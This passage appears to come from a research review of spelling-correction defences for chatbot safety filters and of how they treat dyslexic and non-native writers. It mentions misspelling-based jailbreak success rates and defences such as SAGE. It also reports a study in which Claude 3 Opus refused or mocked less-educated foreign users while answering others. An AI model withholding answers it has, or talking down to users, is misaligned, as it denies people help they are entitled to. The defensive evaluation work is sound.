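Zhang and colleagues also tested SAGE, a published defence that leaves the spelling alone and has the chatbot assess the request before answering it. On the three models from their repeated-attempt test, SAGE cut the success rate after 100 scrambled versions from 62–92% to at most 3%. This is much stronger evidence about chatbots than any of the classifier results, although the models date from 2024. SAGE did much worse against a disguise that doesn't depend on spelling, with up to 67% of requests succeeding. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how SAGE affects harmless requests.

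### From classifiers to chatbots

None of these studies tests whether correcting the spelling of prompts changes how often a current chatbot refuses them, so the evidence for correction comes from classifiers. Old classifiers could not recognize a misspelled word at all, while current chatbots can interpret most light typos. Correction therefore probably helps a small guard classifier more than the chatbot behind it.

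The closest test on chat models, *SpeechJBB* (2026), used speech. It instructed audio models to turn mixed-language speech into a coherent English request and confirm its meaning before answering. Refusals of harmful requests rose modestly for most models, but so did evasive replies, and the effect wasn't limited to harmful requests. When the speech also contained invented words, some models refused noticeably less than they did without the instruction. Trying to repair a message can evidently backfire when the model can't tell what the speaker meant, though the same may not hold for spelling errors.

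### Measurements to demand before adopting a corrector

A high score for restoring words is not enough, as the neutral-word result shows. An operator should ask for these measurements on the complete system:

- **Both error rates, with and without the corrector.** Harmful and harmless requests should each appear in clean and noisy spelling. The clean ones show what the corrector costs people who made no mistakes.
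- **Changed meanings.** People should compare a sample of corrected messages with the originals and count names, numbers and medical terms separately. They should include messages that the corrector left alone but shouldn't have.
- **Errors that the developers did not plan for.** The test needs phonetic spellings, real-word errors, changed first letters and inserted spaces. Someone other than the authors of the rules should choose some of the alterations.
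- **Detection at a fixed total false alarm rate.** If the filter reads two versions of each message, the rate has to include false alarms from both.
- **Repeated attempts by someone who knows about the corrector.** The report should give the attack success rate at several values of N and the number of different texts that remain after correcting 100 misspelled versions of a request.
- **Results for different groups of writers.** These should include non-native and dyslexic writers.
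- **Delay and cost.** Both matter most for correctors that run a language model on every message.

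## Measuring the cost to non-native and dyslexic writers

Suppose a parent with dyslexia asks a chatbot, "Can my dauter take asprin?" The filter or the model may refuse this harmless question because of its spelling. The model may answer, but less accurately than if the question were in standard spelling. A spelling corrector may also change what the question means. "Dauter" is one letter away from "dater" but two away from "daughter", so a simple corrector that prefers the fewest edits would choose the wrong word.

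Each harm needs its own measurement. The over-refusal rate measures wrongful refusals, and comparing a model's answers to clean and noisy versions of the same question shows whether noise makes the answers worse. To find changed meanings, someone has to compare the corrected message with what the writer meant. Correction can reduce refusals and improve answers while garbling some messages, so an operator who measures only one of these effects can't tell whether correction helps a particular group.

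### Refusals that depend on who is asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models treat users differently according to their background. It used Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, which are now outdated. A short biography of the user came before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some on science and some on common misconceptions. The questions were in standard spelling and stayed the same whichever biography came first. The table shows how often each model refused to choose an answer.

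| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude was the only model that refused one group much more often, users who were both foreign and less educated. It declined to tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, although it answered "nuclear" when the prompt included no biography. In other cases it replied that a question was outside the user's experience. It gave other users the right answer, so it was withholding information it had. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's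 replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

All three models also answered the misconception questions significantly less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no biography.

The biographies of non-native speakers combined facts about the person with non-standard English. The villager, for example, mentions that he speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" The researchers also wrote pairs of biographies in very similar language that differed only in the person's education, which helps separate the two effects. On the science questions, Claude scored 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. Because the two biographies were written so similarly, the way the person wrote can't explain much of this 25-point gap.

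The study is therefore evidence that models can react to what they are told about a user. It didn't test whether they react to misspellings, though a model might infer from them that the writer has little education and respond as if it had been told so. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies are partly caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect.

### Typos compared with second-language English

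The Harvard study by Liu and colleagues did vary the questions themselves, adding MulTypo errors to simulated beginners' English. One of its tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The ranges in the table cover eight first languages.

| Model | Clean | Light typos (rate 0.1) | Severe typos (rate 0.7) | Second-language English | Second-language English and severe typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
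| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 68.8–73.7% | 64.1–68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 65.8–69.6% | 61.9–64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 55.3–58.8% | 49.5–52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 47.6–50.2% | 41.9–42.8% |

GPT-5.2 lost less than 1 point with light typos, which are closer to ordinary typing, and 4.9 points with severe typos. It lost 12 to 17 points with second-language English that had no added typos. The drop was smallest for French speakers and largest for Arabic speakers.

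Averaged over the eight languages, GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% on questions with both second-language English and severe typos, 19.7 points below its clean score. A spelling corrector that removed every typo would raise the score to 70.4%, recovering 4.4 points, or a little over a fifth of the gap.

Llama's clean score may be a mistake. It is identical to Qwen's, and light typos appear to lower it by 10.5 points, although they lower Llama's score on the second-language questions by only about 1 point.

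The study probably overstates the difficulty most non-native speakers face. Liu and colleagues chose the beginner level partly to make the effect as visible as possible. Few beginners would write a university-level exam question in English, and rewriting one in a beginner's vocabulary could remove a technical term needed to answer it.

Spelling mattered more in a test of whether models follow instructions. GPT-5.2 scored 78.4% on clean prompts, 64.3% on prompts in second-language English and 52.9% on prompts with severe typos. DeepSeek lost less than 1 point to second-language English but 19 to typos. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* likewise found that spelling errors did more damage than awkward phrasing. The faulty prompts often didn't make the translations worse, but they made the models worse at following the instructions. Spelling correction could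 therefore help non-native writers a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others.

### Word choice and organization

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined which features of non-native English affect language models' answers. The researchers took real Chinese requests for help with writing and had a language model translate them into English of varying skill. They set the levels of content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting) separately, each from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The resulting collection, FABLE, has 190,911 prompts. The researchers sent 5,000 of them to 34 open models, and a judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. The judge read a good translation of the original request, so it could assess whether the answer gave the user what they wanted.

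The models seldom copied misspellings or grammatical mistakes into their answers. But a separate analysis of three models found that they mirrored the request's vocabulary and organization, so a poorly organized request tended to get a less organized answer. This is a particular problem for people who ask a chatbot to write a letter because they don't trust their own English.

More fluent prompts also got better answers. Each extra level in a prompt's score for content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, while a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics had the strongest links to quality, so spelling may well matter too. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disparity comes less from surface mistakes than from word choice and how a request is organized. Their data support this better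 for answer style than for answer quality. They left organization out of the main quality analysis because it overlapped too much with the other scores, and in a smaller analysis of matched requests its link to quality was close to zero.

Spelling correction can still close only part of the gap. By these estimates, raising mechanics from the lowest level to the highest would add at most 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), and some of that would come from punctuation and capitals. The same improvement in content, vocabulary and grammar would add another 0.36 to 1.26 points, which no spelling corrector can provide. If someone writes, "I want ask about medicin, doctor say not with other," a corrector can add the missing "e", but it's still unclear whether "other" means another medicine, another person or something else.

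### Typos in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages in nine ways and measured how the models' medical advice changed. One alteration added typos to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology. The researchers tested GPT-4 and three other models from 2024 or earlier. Because the models' output is partly random, they also repeated the unaltered messages to see how often the advice changed anyway.

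Typos changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home 7.0 percentage points more often than repetition did. They changed advice on whether to see a clinician 3.1 points more often, and advice on tests and referrals 0.9 points more often. The changes didn't consistently mean less care. Models withdrew a recommendation to see a clinician 1.9 points more often with typos than with repetition, but the corresponding shifts for home management and for tests and referrals were within the margin of error. Typos destabilized the advice more than they pushed it in one direction, much as they flipped refusals both ways in earlier experiments.

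In a separate test on 1,333 cases written in clinical language, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. Each of the seven alterations in that test, including writing the whole text in lower case, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. If almost any change to a message lowers accuracy about as much as typos do, correcting the typos will still leave many patients with worse answers. Gourabathina and colleagues generated the typos by program, so their results come from imitations of these patients' messages rather than real ones.

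*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, didn't include typos, but it introduced a control that could be used in noise tests. Physicians also read the altered messages, which differed from the originals in tone or in references to gender. The researchers looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose slightly. If people give the same advice for a misspelled message as for the original, the typos probably haven't changed its meaning, and a model that changes its advice is making a mistake.

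### How dyslexic spelling differs

Dyslexia is a learning disability that affects reading and writing. *Lost in Translation* (Price and Wu, 2025) describes letter substitution as the most common error in dyslexic writing. Dyslexic writers also confuse words that look similar or sound alike, such as "won" and "one". *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) gives examples of split words ("mis understanding"), words run together ("alot") and wrong endings ("warnment" for "warning"). A corrector that handles one word at a time could turn "mis" into "miss" and make the phrase harder to understand.

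*Computer Correction of Real-word Spelling Errors in Dyslexic Text* (Pedler, 2007) reports that spellcheckers at the time largely ignored real-word errors. *A Spellchecker for Dyslexia* (Rello, Ballesteros and Bigham, 2015) estimates that these errors make up nearly 20% of dyslexic writers' errors, which is below the 25 to 40% that *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024) gives for English text in general. The counts come from different collections, but they give no reason to think that dyslexic writers make mostly real-word errors. Dyslexic writers differ from others in how many words they misspell in total.

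Real-word errors can also be the most damaging. In August 2024, Price and Wu added errors to English sentences and translated them into French with four commercial services, including GPT-3.5. Translation quality fell almost linearly as the share of altered words rose. In most of the services, wrong words reduced quality more than wrong letters did. These systems are now old, and the experiment didn't measure refusals. If chatbots behave the same way, a simple spelling corrector would miss the real-word errors and fix only the less damaging ones.

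Price and Wu also collected 170 sentences from an online forum about dyslexia and had to change 15.3% of the words to correct them. They still found fewer typing errors than they expected from studies of dyslexic children's handwriting, probably because spellcheckers and autocorrect had already removed some. A corrector inside a chatbot will also often receive text in which the user's phone or browser has already fixed the easy errors.

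### Spellcheck on and off

O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia*, measured the misspellings that remain after writers use spellcheck. In the study, 18 students with dyslexia and 18 students without it each wrote two short essays in Microsoft Word, one with spellcheck and one without. The program underlined misspellings and offered replacements, but the students decided which to accept.

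| Share of all words | Misspelled, spellcheck off → on | Real-word errors, spellcheck off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Students with dyslexia | 4.35% → 0.03% | 0.39% → 0.98% |
| Other students | 0.82% → 0.17% | 0.35% → 0.32% |

Spellcheck removed nearly all the misspellings in both groups, a large benefit for the students with dyslexia. But their real-word errors more than doubled, while the other students' stayed about the same. If all the extra errors came from choosing the wrong replacement, about one misspelling in seven became the wrong word (0.59 / 4.32). This estimate is rough because the students wrote a different essay in each condition.

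Real-word errors were 8% of all errors in the dyslexic students' essays without spellcheck and 97% with it. A second corrector that looks only for strings missing from its dictionary would miss almost all the errors in the spellchecked text.

University students with dyslexia may have milder difficulties than other dyslexic people. O'Rourke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which dyslexic adults outside education misspelled 8% of words. In another study, from 1996, pupils aged 11 to 14 with learning disabilities corrected only 37% of their errors with the spellcheckers of the time, and in 18% of cases they failed to pick the right word from the list of suggestions. Asking users to confirm a correction is therefore a weaker safeguard for people who also find reading difficult.

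Correctors can also change names and dialect words that the writer spelled correctly. If a corrector's vocabulary lacks the Vietnamese name Anh, it might change "Can Anh take aspirin?" to "Can Ann take aspirin?" If it lacks the Scots word "bairn", meaning child, a question about a sick bairn could become one about a sick barn. In Word, people can add such words to the dictionary, but a corrector on a company's server usually has no personal dictionary. None of these studies measured how often this happens, or how well correctors handle learners' own writing. Pruthi and colleagues' corrector did lose accuracy on one task because it changed names, and the risk is probably greater for people whose names are rare in English text.

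### How an average hides the damage

None of the studies of safety correctors described earlier, from DeepWordBug in 2018 to *Baszta* in 2026, measured results separately for non-native or dyslexic writers, though other studies may have. The figures in this example are invented.

| Writers | Messages | Share damaged | Messages damaged | Share of all damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexic | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 47% |
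| Others | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 53% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.85% | 85 | 100% |

Dyslexic users' messages make up a tenth of the total but 47% of those the corrector damages. An operator who looked only at the average would miss this difference, because the corrector damages fewer than one message in a hundred overall. At a rate of 4% per message, a dyslexic user who sends 20 messages has a 56% chance that the corrector will damage at least one of them (1 − 0.96²⁰), compared with about 10% for other users.

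The average damage rate can also improve while one group's results get worse. Suppose an update halves the rate for other writers to 0.25% and raises it for dyslexic writers to 5%. The corrector then damages about 73 messages instead of 85, and the average falls to 0.73%, but more than two thirds of the damaged messages are now from dyslexic writers.

The essay study alone would suggest a difference between groups smaller than eightfold. With spellcheck off, the students with dyslexia misspelled about five times as many words as the others. If a corrector mishandled the same share of misspellings in each group, it would mishandle about five times as many words from the students with dyslexia. The gap would be wider if their misspellings were harder to interpret, and narrower if writers had spellcheck on their own devices.

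### The case for correction

Correction could also help these writers more than anyone else, because they are the ones blocked by a filter that treats odd spelling as a sign of danger. For example, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged half of the safe requests with typos, and a corrector that restored the intended words would remove most of those false alarms. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged none of those requests, so correction would do little for its users.

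Whether spelling correction spares more messages than it damages depends on the filter. Suppose correction damages 40 of 1,000 messages from dyslexic writers. If the filter wrongly blocks 6% of the messages without correction and 1% with it, correction spares 50 messages from being blocked. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% either way, correction spares none.

Counting messages doesn't fully measure the harm, because some harms are more serious than others. People know when they've been refused and can try again, but they may not notice that a fluent answer is about the wrong medicine. Showing the corrected text only to the filter avoids that risk.

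Many people with dyslexia value help with spelling. Reynolds and Wu (2018), in *I'm never happy with what I write*, found that Facebook users with dyslexia were anxious about their writing and wanted tools to help them express themselves. In an experiment by Hiscox, Leonaviciute and Humby (2014), university students with dyslexia understood a dictated text better when they typed it with autocorrect on. The researchers suggest that autocorrect left them more working memory for the content. Both studies are good evidence that dyslexic writers benefit from correction, but they concern tools that work during writing, when the writer can still see the result. They don't show that dyslexic writers would benefit from a company silently changing their messages after they press send.

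### A fair test

The essay study has most of what a fair test of a safety corrector needs: real writing, results for each group, and correction both on and off. Adapted to a chatbot, the test could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit dyslexic writers, non-native writers with several first languages, and a comparison group. An operator's ordinary logs won't do, because they rarely show who has dyslexia.
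2. The volunteers write harmless questions on their own devices with their usual settings, including some on sensitive subjects such as medicines. They also type some questions from dictation. Everyone then has the same wording, so the groups differ mainly in spelling.
3. Each volunteer says aloud what they meant by each question they composed, and the researchers keep the recording as the reference.
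4. The researchers send every message through the complete system with correction off and on, changing nothing else. They do this twice to see how often the answers change by chance.
5. They count refusals, poor answers and changed meanings for each group. The volunteers check whether the corrected message still asks their question.

Simulated errors can supplement this writing but not replace it. Price and Wu, who built a large simulated collection, warn against using it as a substitute for text by dyslexic people. The messages also shouldn't include personal details that differ between groups, since the 2024 results suggest that a model may react to those instead of the spelling.

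The most informative result is how much more correction changes an outcome for one group than for another:

(rate with correction − rate without) for dyslexic writers − (rate with correction − rate without) for the comparison group

For real-word errors in the essays, this gives (0.98 − 0.39) − (0.32 − 0.35) = 0.62 percentage points. A positive number means that correction increased these errors more for the dyslexic students. A negative number for refusals would mean that correction reduced refusals more for dyslexic writers than for others.

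To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between damage rates of 4% and 0.5%, a test needs roughly 280 messages from each group, and more if each volunteer writes several. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the invented service would include only about 100 from dyslexic writers. If four of those were damaged, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

The test also has to include harmful requests, since the safety corrector is meant to help catch them. Researchers can produce these without asking volunteers to write them, by adding the kinds of misspelling found in each group's harmless messages to a standard set of harmful requests. They can then measure how many more requests the filter catches with correction on than with it off.
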